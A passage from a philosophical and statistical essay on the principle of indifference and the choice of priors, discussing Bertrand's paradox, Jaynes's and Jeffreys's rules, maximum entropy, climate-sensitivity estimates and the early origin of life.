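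The cube factory is similar. Side lengths might be uniformly distributed if a machine cuts a rod to a random length and makes each cube to match, while volumes might be uniformly distributed if it pours a random amount of molten metal. Anyone who found out how the factory worked could choose between the answers, or reject them all if the machine always made 1.9 cm cubes.

But the reasoner doesn't know how the factory works. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, quotes an objection from van Fraassen that Marinoff left unanswered. If someone has to tell us which quantity is uniform, we no longer need the principle of indifference, which was meant to turn an incomplete description into a definite problem. Shackel concedes part of Marinoff's possible reply, that giving a specified quantity a flat distribution still uses the principle, but the principle then achieves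 much less than its defenders hoped.

Shackel also denies that a question with several answers must really be several questions. There may be many ways to get to the riverside, but someone who asks how to get there has asked one question. He thinks Bertrand could likewise be asking about random choice in general. This is debatable for the chord, since "at random" suggests a procedure, and it is fair to ask which one. The cube factory is a harder case for Marinoff because we can state it without mentioning randomness. We can ask how confident someone should be that the next cube's side is at most 1 cm if all they know is that no side exceeds 2 cm. That question specifies the evidence completely, so if the principle can't answer it, ambiguous wording isn't the reason.

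### Averaging over the descriptions

If ignorance justifies a flat prior, perhaps it also justifies one over the methods, but this brings back the partition problem. Giving Bertrand's three methods equal weight yields (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 13/36. The same approach gives 7/24, or 29%, for the cube factory. A cube's diagonal is proportional to its side, so a flat prior over the diagonal also gives 1/2. Adding the diagonal as a fourth description raises the average to 34%.

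Shackel calls this strategy meta-indifference. He argues that probability can be spread evenly over the possible priors in infinitely many ways, that some of these contradict one another, and that appealing to indifference again at a higher level starts an endless regress.

Sassoli de Bianchi, who had proposed an average of this kind with the physicist Diederik Aerts in 2014, answers that the regress stops once we have chosen a scale. If we divide the scale into cells of equal length and require that rearranging them not change the weight each prior gets, every allowed way of averaging gives the same result, the flat prior on that scale. That prior gives 1/2 if the scale is the cubes' side length and 1/8 if it is their volume, so the averaging doesn't tell us which scale to choose.

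He accepts this limit and proves a theorem about it. On a scale from 0 to 2 where equal lengths have equal probabilities, the interval from 0 to 1 has probability 1/2. If we squeeze that interval into the space from 0 to 1/2 and expand the rest to fill the space from 1/2 to 2, the scale still runs from 0 to 2, but its first quarter now has probability 1/2 instead of 1/4. So no probability distribution can stay the same under every rearrangement and every stretching of the scale. Sassoli de Bianchi concludes that the notion of size has to come from a physical description of what is being randomised, which nobody has supplied for the cube factory.

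### Does the principle fail?

In 2007 Shackel concluded that the paradox refutes the principle of indifference in its general form. He argued that the question about the chord is definite and that the principle is supposed to be enough to answer every such question, yet it gives contradictory answers. He put much of the blame on the lack of any natural way to measure a set of chords. The cube factory suggests that contradictions can arise without this lack, since the problem there is too many natural measures (length, area and volume).

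Someone can accept this argument and still keep a more modest principle that doesn't apply to every question. Shackel has moved in this direction. In 2024 he wrote that the principle is a necessary truth, since it makes no sense to think the king of hearts more probable than the ace of spades without a reason to expect one card over another. His book of that year, also called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, ends by proposing a more general principle that restricts where indifference applies. A restriction would remove the contradiction in the cube factory either by allowing exactly one of the flat priors or by leaving the reasoner without an answer.

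Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, argue that the paradox is about labelling. If we rename the faces of a die, or relabel any other finite list, a flat prior over the old names is still flat over the new ones. They interpret Bertrand's paradox as a proof that this does not always hold for continuous quantities. In their view, the paradox refutes only the expectation that it does, which they call labelling invariance.

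A later paper, *The Maxim of Probabilism, with special regard to Reichenbach* (Rédei and Gyenis, 2021), says that two probability models have the same structure when a one-to-one match between their outcomes also matches their events and preserves every probability. The flat priors over side and volume pass this test, because multiplying every side length by four turns a flat prior from 0 to 2 into a flat prior from 0 to 8. But that match pairs a side of 1 cm with a volume of 4 cm³, which belongs to a different cube. If we instead match each side length with the volume of the same cube, "side at most 1 cm" goes with "volume at most 1 cm³", but the first has probability 1/2 and the second 1/8. The labels themselves don't change any probabilities. The two priors have the same mathematical structure but are different models of the factory, and probability theory can allow both without contradiction.

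This account of the mathematics is convincing. It also explains why scientists, who choose a model and test it against data, can use flat distributions without contradiction. But a reasoner who has seen no cubes still has to choose between the models, and knowing that they differ doesn't help. Gyenis and Rédei don't claim that it does. They argue that no version of the principle of indifference can guarantee accurate probabilities or successful predictions. Even if everyone agreed on a flat prior over side length, the factory might make hardly any cubes smaller than 1 cm.

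## Can a rule pick out the right thing to be flat over?

The principle of indifference gives contradictory answers only because people can describe the same possibilities in more than one way. A rule that always chose one description would remove the contradictions. For the cube factory, the rule would have to choose between side length, face area and volume, using only the fact that no side is longer than 2 cm.

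### The finest partition

One proposal is to be flat over the most specific possibilities. Barrett and LaCroix (2020), in *Epistemology and the Structure of Language*, point out that under indifference the probability of rolling a one on a die is 1/6 or 1/2, depending on whether the alternatives are the other five faces or just "not one". Under the proposed rule, the prior is flat over the six faces, and on Norton's board it is flat over the 13 squares rather than the rows or columns.

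But many possibilities have no most specific version. At the plant, a hardware failure might be a worn bearing, a worn bearing on the left pump, or a worn bearing on the left pump on a Tuesday. An engineer has to stop subdividing somewhere, and the stopping point affects the probability a flat prior gives each cause.

The rule has a worse problem when there is a finest level. If the most specific possibilities are complete records, the rule gives Carnap's m†, a prior under which observing some individuals never changes the probabilities for the others. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, imagines a world with 1,000 ravens, each black or white, of which we have seen 100, all black. Under this prior, the probability that the other 900 are all black is 1/2⁹⁰⁰. A reasoner could avoid this by stopping at a coarser level, such as the number of black ravens, but would need a reason to stop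 there that the rule doesn't provide.

### Jaynes's symmetries

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973) argued that indifference should apply to problems instead of events. If someone has the same information in two problems, they should assign the same probabilities in both. In a simple example, card players don't know what order the deck was in before it was shuffled, so the probability they assign to a hand shouldn't depend on that order.

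Bertrand's question about the chord doesn't specify the circle's size, its location or the direction from which someone views it. Jaynes argued that if the question has a definite answer, it can't depend on any of these. He pictured the chord as a long straw tossed onto a circle on the floor and worked out what each symmetry requires.

Rotating the circle doesn't change the problem, so the probability density of the chord's midpoint can depend only on the midpoint's distance from the centre.

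**Scale.** Let F(x) be the probability that the midpoint's distance from the centre is at most x times the circle's radius. Draw a smaller circle with the same centre and *a* times the radius. A straw crosses the smaller circle exactly when its midpoint lies inside it. Of the straws that cross it, a fraction F(ax)/F(a) have midpoints within x times the smaller radius from the centre. The problem is the same for the smaller circle, so this fraction must equal F(x). That gives F(ax) = F(a) × F(x), and the solutions are F(x) = x^q for any positive q. A chord is longer than the triangle's side when its midpoint is less than half the radius from the centre, which has probability 1/2^q. The scale requirement therefore allows the answers 1/2 (when q = 1) and 1/4 (when q = 2), but rules out Bertrand's endpoint method. That method gives F(1/2) = 1/3, so F(1/4) would have to be 1/9, but it is about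 0.16.

If the circle moves 1 cm at right angles to all the straws that point in one direction, the distance between its centre and each of those straws changes by 1 cm. The problem is the same after this translation, so the density of the distances must also stay the same. Only a flat density meets that requirement, so q = 1 and the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes tested the result with a colleague, Charles Tyler. They tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across, then sorted the 128 successful tosses into ten ranges of chord length. The counts fitted the predicted distribution very closely. Jaynes's explanation was that any other distribution of straws would look different on a slightly displaced circle, and a person who can barely hit the circle doesn't have the skill to produce such a difference.

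### Straws, darts and falling sticks

The experiment shows that Jaynes's analysis is right for straws, but Bertrand didn't specify how to choose the chord. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, applied the same three symmetries to other ways of choosing a chord and got Bertrand's other two answers.

Suppose someone throws darts, each with a straw that pivots on it, and turns each straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If the circle moves a little, the dart stays in the same place on the floor. Translation invariance now requires the density per unit area to be the same everywhere, so q = 2 and the answer is 1/4.

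For the answer 1/3, Drory stood a pointed stick on the circumference and let it fall. The stick can mark a chord in two circles only if both pass through the point where it stands, so the only translations that matter are those that turn the circle about that point. The density must therefore be flat over the angle at which the stick falls. The stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 releases, and 123 of those falls, or 34%, marked a long chord. The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the result fits 1/3 and is far from 1/2.

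The falling stick selects a chord directly, just as the straw does, so a defender of Jaynes can't single out the straw by saying that a dart selects only a point. Drory concludes that Jaynes's method helps find the right distribution after someone has specified a procedure, but that it can't specify the procedure. This seems right to me, because "the circle could be anywhere" is a different requirement for a straw, a dart and a stick, and the wording of the question doesn't specify which one to use.

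### Reciprocals and powers

Symmetry looks more promising for the wine-and-water problem, where the ratio of wine to water, x, lies between 1/3 and 3. A log-uniform prior is flat over log x, so its density over x is proportional to 1/x. Switching to the ratio of water to wine, 1/x, only changes the sign of the logarithm. This reverses the log scale without stretching it, so the density over the logarithm stays flat.

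The probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water is therefore the same whichever ratio we use. The favourable range runs from 1/3 to 2 for wine to water, and from 1/2 to 3 for water to wine. Both give log 6/log 9, or about 0.82. The same prior resolves the conflict over the pump that fails between one and four times a year. It gives a probability of 1/2 that the pump fails more than twice a year, and the same probability that the average time between failures is under six months.

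Raising a quantity to a power only multiplies its logarithm by a constant, so a log-uniform prior over a cube's side is also log-uniform over its volume. According to Kass and Wasserman's *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996), this was Harold Jeffreys's main reason for using a density of 1/σ for an unknown standard deviation σ.

This doesn't solve the cube factory problem, because the sides can be arbitrarily close to zero and the total of 1/x from zero upwards is infinite. Someone must choose a minimum side, and the answer depends on that choice. With a minimum of 0.5 cm, the probability that the side is at most 1 cm is 50%. With a minimum of 0.1 cm, it is 77%, and it approaches 100% as the minimum approaches zero.

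The wine-and-water answer is not secure either. Swapping the liquids also leaves a flat prior over wine's fraction of the mixture unchanged, and that prior gives 5/6. Ruling it out would require another symmetry, such as that doubling the ratio makes no difference, but the limits of 1/3 and 3 don't fit that symmetry. Jaynes admitted he didn't know how to apply his method here. He suspected the problem leaves so much unspecified that no prior can have all the symmetries it implies.

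### Jeffreys's rule

In 1946 Jeffreys proposed a more general rule, which makes the prior density for an unknown θ proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information. Suppose a model gives data x the probability p(x | θ). For any particular x, the slope of log p(x | θ) shows how quickly that probability changes as θ varies. I(θ) is the average of the squared slope over the data that the model predicts at θ, so it is large where a small change in θ makes a noticeable difference to the data.

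To see why Jeffreys's rule survives a change of variable, let φ = g(θ) be another description of the same unknown. A slope with respect to φ is the slope with respect to θ divided by g′(θ), so the Fisher information for φ is I(θ)/g′(θ)², and its square root is √I(θ)/|g′(θ)|. The change-of-variables rule gives the same result when we convert the prior for θ into a prior for φ. Two people who describe the unknown differently and each apply Jeffreys's rule therefore reach the same beliefs.

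With two possible causes, let q be hardware's long-run share of the failures. A hardware failure has probability q, and the slope of log q is 1/q. A software failure has probability 1 − q, and the slope of log(1 − q) is −1/(1 − q). The average square is

q × 1/q² + (1 − q) × 1/(1 − q)² = 1/(q(1 − q)).

The prior is proportional to 1/√(q(1 − q)), which is the Dirichlet prior with α = 1/2. The rule gives the same α for any number of causes. At the plant with three causes, a reasoner who traces the first failure to hardware then gives a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%, that the second is also due to hardware. Under a flat prior over spectra, that probability is 50%.

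Jeffreys's rule gives a prior that depends on the model of the data. Suppose an inspector is about to measure the next cube with callipers that have the same typical error at every size. The Fisher information for the side is then constant, so the rule gives a flat prior over side length and a probability of 1/2 that the side is at most 1 cm. If the inspector is about to weigh the cube instead, on scales with a constant error, the rule gives a flat prior over volume and a probability of 1/8. The choice between callipers and scales seems irrelevant to what anyone should believe about a cube that already exists.

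### When there are many unknowns

In *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*, Berger (2025) calls Jeffreys's rule "great" for a single unknown and "bad in higher dimensions". In one of his examples, each of many objects has its own unknown size, and someone measures each object twice with the same instrument to learn the variance of the instrument's errors. The differences within each pair of measurements contain plenty of information about this variance, but every additional object makes the Jeffreys prior put more weight on small variances. As the number of objects grows, the posterior concentrates around half the true variance.

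*Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) gives an example with 1,000 categories and three observations, which we can treat as three failures among 1,000 parts. Suppose one part has failed twice, another once, and the rest never. Jeffreys's rule adds half an imaginary failure to every part, or 500 in total. The two parts that caused all the failures so far then get a combined share of only 4/503, or 0.8%, of expected future failures. A flat prior over spectra does even worse, giving them 0.5%. Berger and colleagues write that they know of no case with several unknowns in which they would recommend Jeffreys's rule.

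Many statisticians use reference priors instead. A reference prior maximises the information a reasoner can expect to gain from unlimited repetitions of an experiment. In ordinary problems with one unknown, it agrees with Jeffreys's rule. With several unknowns, it depends on which ones the reasoner wants to learn about. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) notes that the current method requires the reasoner to rank all the unknowns strictly in order of interest.

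For someone interested in a single part's share, the problem effectively has two categories, that part and everything else. After the three failures, this gives the part that failed twice an expected share of 2.5/4, or 62.5%. The same analysis gives 37.5% to the part that failed once and 12.5% to each part that has never failed. The 1,000 estimates add up to 12,575%, so although each may be a reasonable answer to its own question, nobody could hold them all at once as beliefs about the same plant.

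Berger and colleagues therefore looked for one prior whose results come close, on average, to those of all the separate analyses. For K categories, they recommend a Dirichlet prior with α of about 1/K. This gives much more sensible expected shares: 50% for the part that failed twice, 25% for the part that failed once, and 25% for the other 998 parts combined. But such a small α makes it likely in advance that a handful of parts cause nearly all the failures, so an engineer who expects failures to be spread widely has good reason to reject this prior.

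Abbott and Machta (2023), in *Far from Asymptopia*, found a similar problem in scientific models where most of the unknowns barely affect the data. One of their models adds up decay curves, such as those of a mixture of radioactive substances with unknown decay rates. They fitted versions of this model to the same 26 noisy readings. Jeffreys's rule gave a reasonable fit with three unknown rates, but with 26 unknown rates it pulled the posterior more than 20 standard deviations away from the data. The rule treats every unknown as equally important, so it puts most of the probability where the unimportant unknowns have the most room to vary.

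Their alternative prior maximises the expected information from the amount of data the experiment will actually produce. It removes the bias, and approaches Jeffreys's prior only when there is an enormous amount of data. But it usually puts all the probability on separate points, which change if someone plans to take more readings. It may be a good way to analyse an experiment, but it doesn't plausibly describe what anyone believes about decay rates.

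### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also promoted the rule of choosing the highest-entropy distribution that fits the available information when that information isn't enough to determine the probabilities. Suppose hardware failures stop the plant for one hour, software failures for two and human errors for three, and an engineer knows only that the expected stoppage is 2.5 hours. The rule gives 11.6% to hardware, 26.8% to software and 61.6% to human error. Without that information, it gives 1/3 to each.

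For a finite list, then, maximum entropy extends the principle of indifference, and its answer depends on the list in the same way.

For a continuous quantity, the obvious formula for entropy replaces the sum with an integral, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. Its value depends on how we describe the quantity, because stretching the scale lowers the density. The table gives the values for two priors over the cubes, using natural logarithms.

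| Prior | Entropy calculated over side length | Entropy calculated over volume |
|---|---|---|
| Flat over side length | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Flat over volume | 0.26 | 2.08 |

Each prior has the higher entropy on its own scale, so the rule recommends whichever quantity the reasoner used in the calculation.

Jaynes compared p with a background measure, m, using −∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx. A change of variable multiplies p and m by the same factor, so their ratio and the entropy stay the same. But if the reasoner has no other information, the distribution with the highest entropy is proportional to m. The choice between side length and volume is now a choice of m, which maximum entropy doesn't determine. Jaynes hoped to determine m from symmetry, which brings back the problem of deciding which symmetries apply.

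### Simplicity and natural categories

All the rules so far try to treat some set of possibilities equally. Ray Solomonoff's approach instead gives more probability to simpler ones. It measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A sequence of a thousand black ravens needs only a short program, while most particular mixtures of black and white need a long one. A reasoner with this prior can therefore learn from the first hundred ravens. Schwarz points out that this prior keeps a form of indifference, because complete sequences of equal complexity get equal probability.

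But the length of a program depends on the programming language. *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors* (Avni, 2024) compares an endless sequence of zeros with a sequence of twenty zeros followed by endless ones. In a typical language, the shortest program has 19 characters for the all-zero sequence and 55 for the mixed one. If the language also has a command for "twenty zeros, then ones", the program for the mixed sequence shrinks to 13 characters. If each extra character halves the probability, the all-zero sequence is about 69 billion times as probable as the mixed one in the original language. In the extended language, the mixed sequence is 64 times as probable as the all-zero one, so someone who uses that language and has seen twenty zeros would expect a one next.

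Solomonoff's defenders can reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. A program of fixed length can translate one general-purpose language into another, so their measures of complexity never differ by more than a constant. But that constant can be arbitrarily large, and it matters most when there are few data.

One could insist on a language whose words stand for real divisions in nature. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show why this might be necessary. In Avni's version, an emerald is grue if it is one of the first twenty observed and green, or if it comes later and is blue. If the first twenty are green, they are also grue, so a reasoner who treats "grue" as a basic word could expect the next to be blue. Darren Bradley, following David Lewis, allows only descriptions that use natural properties, which would rule out "grue" but not "green".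 This requires reasoners to know which properties are natural before they have any evidence. Avni's alternative avoids that requirement by recording only which of a person's experiences are indistinguishable. It still needs a measure of how simple the resulting pattern is, and Avni grants that perhaps nobody has found one.

Ordinary words may also carry information about the world because of how people came to use them. Barrett and LaCroix simulated a sender who sees one of ten equally common situations and has only two signals to describe it to a receiver. The receiver then picks one of ten actions, and both players become more likely to repeat choices that succeed. After a million rounds, the two signals divided the situations five to five in 31% of the runs, and either five to five or six to four in 79%. In those runs, treating the two signals as equally probable would be roughly accurate.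 Barrett and LaCroix don't think this justifies indifference in a natural language, since speakers have no way of knowing how closely their words match the frequencies of things.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Information that someone must supply |
|---|---|
| Finest partition | A list of the smallest possibilities |
| Symmetry | Which changes leave the problem the same |
| Jeffreys's rule | A model of how the unknown affects the data |
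| Reference priors | The same kind of model and, with several unknowns, a ranking by interest |
| Maximum entropy | A list of possibilities or a background measure |
| Simplicity | A language for describing hypotheses |

Someone who knows only that a cube's side is at most 2 cm has none of this information, so they can't use any of these rules to determine what to be flat over. Any rule that gives an answer uses further information, such as the type of measuring instrument or a minimum size.

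Jeffreys eventually stopped looking for a uniquely correct prior. Kass and Wasserman report that in 1931 he thought any body of data gave a claim exactly one probability, and that anyone who assigned a different one was wrong. By 1955 he was suggesting that scientists could choose between equally good rules by international agreement, as they had with units of measurement. He replied "but who needs a definition?" when Leonard Savage objected that nobody had defined what it is to "know nothing".

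A convention for choosing priors lets scientists compare results, but it doesn't make the priors accurate. Almost any sensible convention works when the sample is large, but Kass and Wasserman warn against relying on any default when the sample is small compared with the number of unknowns.

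## How much does the choice matter when data are weak?

Suppose investigators at the plant trace the first two failures to software. The probability that software also caused the third is 3/5 under a flat prior over spectra (α = 1) and 0.78 under a Dirichlet prior with α = 1/3, which gives more weight to lopsided spectra. Under a flat prior over complete records, the probability is still 1/3.

After settling 200 failures, the investigators have traced 120 of them, or 60%, to software. The updating formula now gives 0.596 when α = 1 and 0.599 when α = 1/3, so the gap between them has shrunk from 18 percentage points to 0.3. The flat prior over records still gives 1/3, as it would with any amount of data.

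Whether 200 failures are a lot of data depends on the prior. With three causes, α = 1 adds three imaginary cases in total and α = 100 adds 300. After the same 200 failures, someone with α = 100 gives software a probability of only 0.44. They would need about 20,000 failures, with the same proportion due to software, to reach the 0.596 that α = 1 gives after 200.

### When posteriors converge

Data can overwhelm a prior because likelihoods multiply. A record in which software caused 120 of 200 failures is 56 times as probable if software's long-run share is 60% as it is if the share is 50%. With 1,200 of 2,000, the record is about 3 × 10¹⁷ times as probable. The prior ratio between the two shares stays the same, so enough data in this proportion will outweigh any finite preference for 50%.

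This works only if the reasoners agree on how probable the data are under each hypothesis and the data can tell the hypotheses apart. The number of unknowns must also not keep growing with the data, and each reasoner must start with some probability on every range around the true value, however narrow.

A flat prior over records fails the last condition because it amounts to certainty that each cause's long-run share is exactly 1/3. Any range that leaves out 1/3 has probability zero, and no likelihood ratio, however large, can raise it.

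The failure is easy to miss because this prior gives every finite record a positive probability. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two reasoners agree about which events have probability zero, each is certain that their predictions will eventually merge. But they have to agree even about events that depend on the whole infinite series. Someone with a flat prior over records is certain that software's long-run share will be exactly 1/3, while someone with a flat prior over spectra gives that exact value a probability of zero.

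### What more data can't settle

Suppose the plant's log has only two headings, "hardware" and "other". From a thousand entries we could estimate hardware's share quite accurately, but we would learn nothing about how the rest divides between software and human error. However long the log gets, the probability that one of these two causes at least nine times as many failures as the other stays at 20% under a flat prior over spectra and 53% with α = 1/3.

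Two priors can also give similar probabilities for common causes but different ones for rare causes. If the 200 failures include no human errors, the probability that the next failure is a human error is 0.49% with α = 1 and 0.17% with α = 1/3. Both probabilities approach zero as more failures occur without a human error, but the first remains about three times the second. That ratio matters to someone deciding whether to pay for training that would prevent such errors.

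### An estimate one standard error above zero

The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a simple example of a flat prior producing too much confidence in *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019). A study estimates an effect at 1, with a standard error of 1. With a flat prior, the posterior for the true effect is a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and 84% of it lies above zero, so the reasoner should accept odds of 5 to 1 that the effect is positive. But an estimate this far from zero is about what we would expect from noise alone, and Gelman thinks anyone who regularly offered such bets would soon go bankrupt.

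The flat prior causes this by treating huge effects as being as plausible as small ones. If true effects in a field are usually small compared with the standard error, many estimates of +1 come from effects that are slightly negative. In the table, bell curves centred on zero replace the flat prior.

| Standard deviation of the prior, in standard errors | Probability that the effect is positive |
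|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 83% |
| Flat prior | 84% |

If the first row describes the field, someone who bets $5 to win $1 on each such estimate will lose about $1.40 per bet on average.

Gelman gives the example of a survey in which attractive parents seemed to have more daughters. The result was weak after correction for the number of comparisons, but a flat prior still gave a 90% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. Known influences on the sex ratio, such as the mother's age, change the proportion of girls by less than half a percentage point. A prior that takes this into account lowers the probability to about 60%.

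Several readers defended the 84%. One pointed out that an estimate of 1 is as hard to distinguish from a true effect of 2 as from zero. Another imagined judging by eye that an object was about an inch long, then measuring it with a precise gauge. The uncertainty in the judgment by eye spans thousands of the gauge's standard errors, so the prior is nearly flat around the gauge's reading. If the gauge reads one standard error over an inch, 5 to 1 are fair odds that the object is longer than an inch.

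Both sides can be right, since the gauge and the survey need different priors. Gelman replied that he objects to using flat priors by default, not to the mathematics. In many fields, researchers know that large effects are rare, and a flat prior leaves that knowledge out.

### Climate sensitivity

Climate scientists had a similar argument, with much higher stakes, about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. According to *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026), the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

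Scientists can also describe the same unknown with the feedback parameter, which is the extra heat the Earth sends to space for each degree of warming. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, and the Earth warms until it sheds that much extra heat. Sensitivity is therefore 3.7 divided by the feedback parameter, so a small feedback parameter means a lot of warming.

A prior can't be flat over both climate sensitivity and feedback, just as it can't be flat over both a pump's failure rate and the time between its failures. The climate scientist James Annan pointed out in a blog post, *comment on frame et al* (2006), that a flat prior over sensitivity makes 10 to 20 °C ten times as probable as 2.5 to 3.5 °C. Under a flat prior over feedback, the lower range is 2.3 times as probable as the higher one.

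Suppose someone measures the feedback parameter as 1.85 ± 0.6, where 0.6 is the standard error. The central value corresponds to 2 °C of warming. The table shows the result of combining this measurement with different priors.

| Prior | Median sensitivity | 95% upper limit | Probability of more than 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat over feedback | 2.0 °C | 4.3 °C | 2% |
| Flat over warming, 0 to 10 °C | 2.8 °C | 7.9 °C | 12% |
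| Flat over warming, 0 to 20 °C | 3.0 °C | 14 °C | 22% |
| Flat over warming, 0 to 50 °C | 3.5 °C | 38 °C | 33% |

The measurement can't rule out extreme warming because extreme values of sensitivity all correspond to nearly the same feedback. Raising sensitivity from 20 to 50 °C lowers the feedback parameter only from 0.19 to 0.07, a change that is a small fraction of the standard error. The likelihood therefore levels off instead of falling to zero, and each extra degree the prior allows adds almost the same amount of probability. Annan and Julia Hargreaves explain this in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* (2006). They also point out that a flat prior over warming needs an upper limit to give a usable posterior, and that the answer depends heavily on the limit chosen.

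The effect was just as large with real data. A 2006 analysis of satellite measurements made assumptions about errors that correspond roughly to a flat prior over feedback. The IPCC's 2007 report restated the result using a flat prior over sensitivity. According to Nic Lewis's *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014), this raised the median estimate of sensitivity from about 1.6 to 2.4 °C and the 95% upper limit from about 3.5 to 14.2 °C.

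The argument for a flat prior over sensitivity came from Frame, Booth and colleagues in *Constraining climate forecasts* (2005). They showed that the choice of prior explained much of the disagreement between published upper limits. They then proposed using a prior that is flat over whatever quantity one wants to estimate. By that rule, someone interested in long-run warming should use a prior that is flat over sensitivity.

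Annan and Hargreaves object that this rule makes a reasoner contradict themselves. Suppose an instrument with a standard error of 0.5 measures a positive quantity X as 2. Someone who wants to know X uses a flat prior over X and gets a 2.3% probability that X is greater than 3. If they want to know X⁴ instead, they use a flat prior over X⁴ and get a 7.8% probability that X⁴ is greater than 81, which is the same claim because 3⁴ is 81.

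Someone who accepts both numbers would accept bets that are certain to lose money. They would pay 97 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if X is below 3, and 7 cents for one that returns a dollar if X⁴ is above 81. Together the tickets cost $1.04 and return exactly one dollar whatever X is. This is a decisive objection to the rule if its results are supposed to be beliefs. A flat prior over sensitivity alone doesn't have this flaw, but the rule was the main reason for preferring that prior.

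#### Expert priors and Jeffreys's rule

Annan and Hargreaves prefer a prior that represents what scientists believed before seeing the data. They argue that nobody held the flat prior from 0 to 20 °C, which gives a 70% probability to more than 6 °C of warming. When they combined the satellite data with a prior based on a 1990s survey of experts, the 5–95% range was 1.2 to 3.6 °C.

They tested whether this prior produces a moderate answer by assuming one. A prior with a much longer tail, which gives a 15% probability to more than 6 °C and 5% to more than 10 °C, widened the range only to 1.3–4.2 °C. If the data had pointed to a very weak feedback of 0.4 ± 0.1, the same prior would have given 6.4–14.3 °C, so it doesn't prevent strong evidence from showing that sensitivity is high.

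Nic Lewis found that the 2005 paper by Frame and colleagues had used probability distributions where its method needed likelihoods. They accepted this in a 2014 correction, which also fixed a mistake about dates. The correction raised their upper limit under a flat prior from 11.6 to 14.5 °C, but they maintained that their main conclusion, about the importance of priors, still held.

Lewis then reanalysed the data with Jeffreys's rule. His results almost matched those of a method that uses no prior. A flat prior over sensitivity raised the median by nearly half and the upper limit almost threefold. But Lewis's prior falls to less than a hundredth of its peak at a sensitivity of 5 °C, and he expects most climate scientists to find it ridiculous. He replies that its shape describes how informative the data are at different sensitivities, not what anyone believes about the climate.

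These positions partly address different questions. Annan's blog post distinguishes what one study shows by itself from what we should believe given everything we know. Lewis's prior is a reasonable tool for the first question, and its agreement with a method that needs no prior counts in its favour. An expert prior makes more sense for the second, as long as the experts haven't already used the same data. The survey that Annan and Hargreaves used came out more than ten years before the satellite analysis.

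The climate scientist Judith Curry argued in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011) that scientists knew too little to justify any single probability distribution. She was also not convinced by Annan and Hargreaves's upper limit of about 4 °C.

More evidence has since made the choice of prior less important. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, combined studies of feedback processes, the historical record of warming and evidence about ancient climates. Their 5–95% range was 2.3 to 4.7 °C. When they tried other priors and assumptions about the evidence, the range stayed within 2.0 to 5.7 °C. The upper limit moved by at most one degree, compared with more than ten for the satellite data alone. They still advise more caution about the 5–95% ranges than about their 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9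 °C.

### Life's early start on Earth

Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable. This may be weaker evidence than it seems that life starts easily on planets like ours. Intelligent observers may take billions of years to evolve, so if life had started late, we might not be here.

The astrophysicists David Spiegel and Edwin Turner analysed this argument in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2012). They assumed that life has a constant but unknown chance per unit of time of starting on a suitable planet, and allowed for the fact that observers can exist only where life started early enough.

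A simplified version shows how much their conclusion depends on the prior. Suppose life began within 0.4 billion years, and observers could exist only if it began within 2 billion years. If life starts very easily, an early start was almost certain. If it starts extremely rarely, on the few planets where it begins in time, it is about equally likely to begin at any moment in the 2-billion-year window, so the chance that it begins in the first 0.4 billion years is 1/5. Our early start can therefore favour a fast process over a slow one by a factor of at most five.

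The next table gives the probability that the rate is more than one start per billion years, before and after taking the early start into account. These probabilities are for a rate assumed to lie between 0.001 and 1,000 starts per billion years.

| Flat over | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 99.9% | 99.97% |
| Logarithm of the rate | 50% | 80% |
| Average waiting time | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The evidence raises the probability of a fast process in every row, but the prior largely determines the conclusion. The prior over the logarithm, which looks like a compromise, also depends on an arbitrary limit. If the lowest possible rate is one start per 10¹¹ billion years, the two figures for that prior become 21% and 54%. Spiegel and Turner likewise concluded that the data are compatible with life being extremely rare. They said finding a second, independent origin of life would be much stronger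 evidence.

The astronomer David Kipping tried to reduce this dependence in *An objective Bayesian analysis of life's early start and our late arrival* (2020). He treated the time that intelligence takes to evolve as another unknown, and compared how well fast and slow origins of life explain the dates. The earliest microfossils favoured a fast origin by a factor of at least 2.8, and more disputed traces of carbon favoured it by 8.7. His *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) used a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, which raised the factor to about 13.

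A factor of 13 is useful evidence, but the conclusion still depends on the prior odds it multiplies. Someone who began with even odds now thinks a fast origin 13 times as probable as a slow one, while someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against a fast origin is still at about 77 to 1 against. Kipping's results shift both people toward a fast origin, but they don't remove the disagreement that Spiegel and Turner described.

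### The most influential time in history

Some questions have no repeated cases to learn from. One is whether people alive today have more influence over the long-run future than anyone else ever will. The philosopher William MacAskill discussed it in a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He used "influence" to mean the expected good that someone can do by spending a given amount directly instead of investing it for later.

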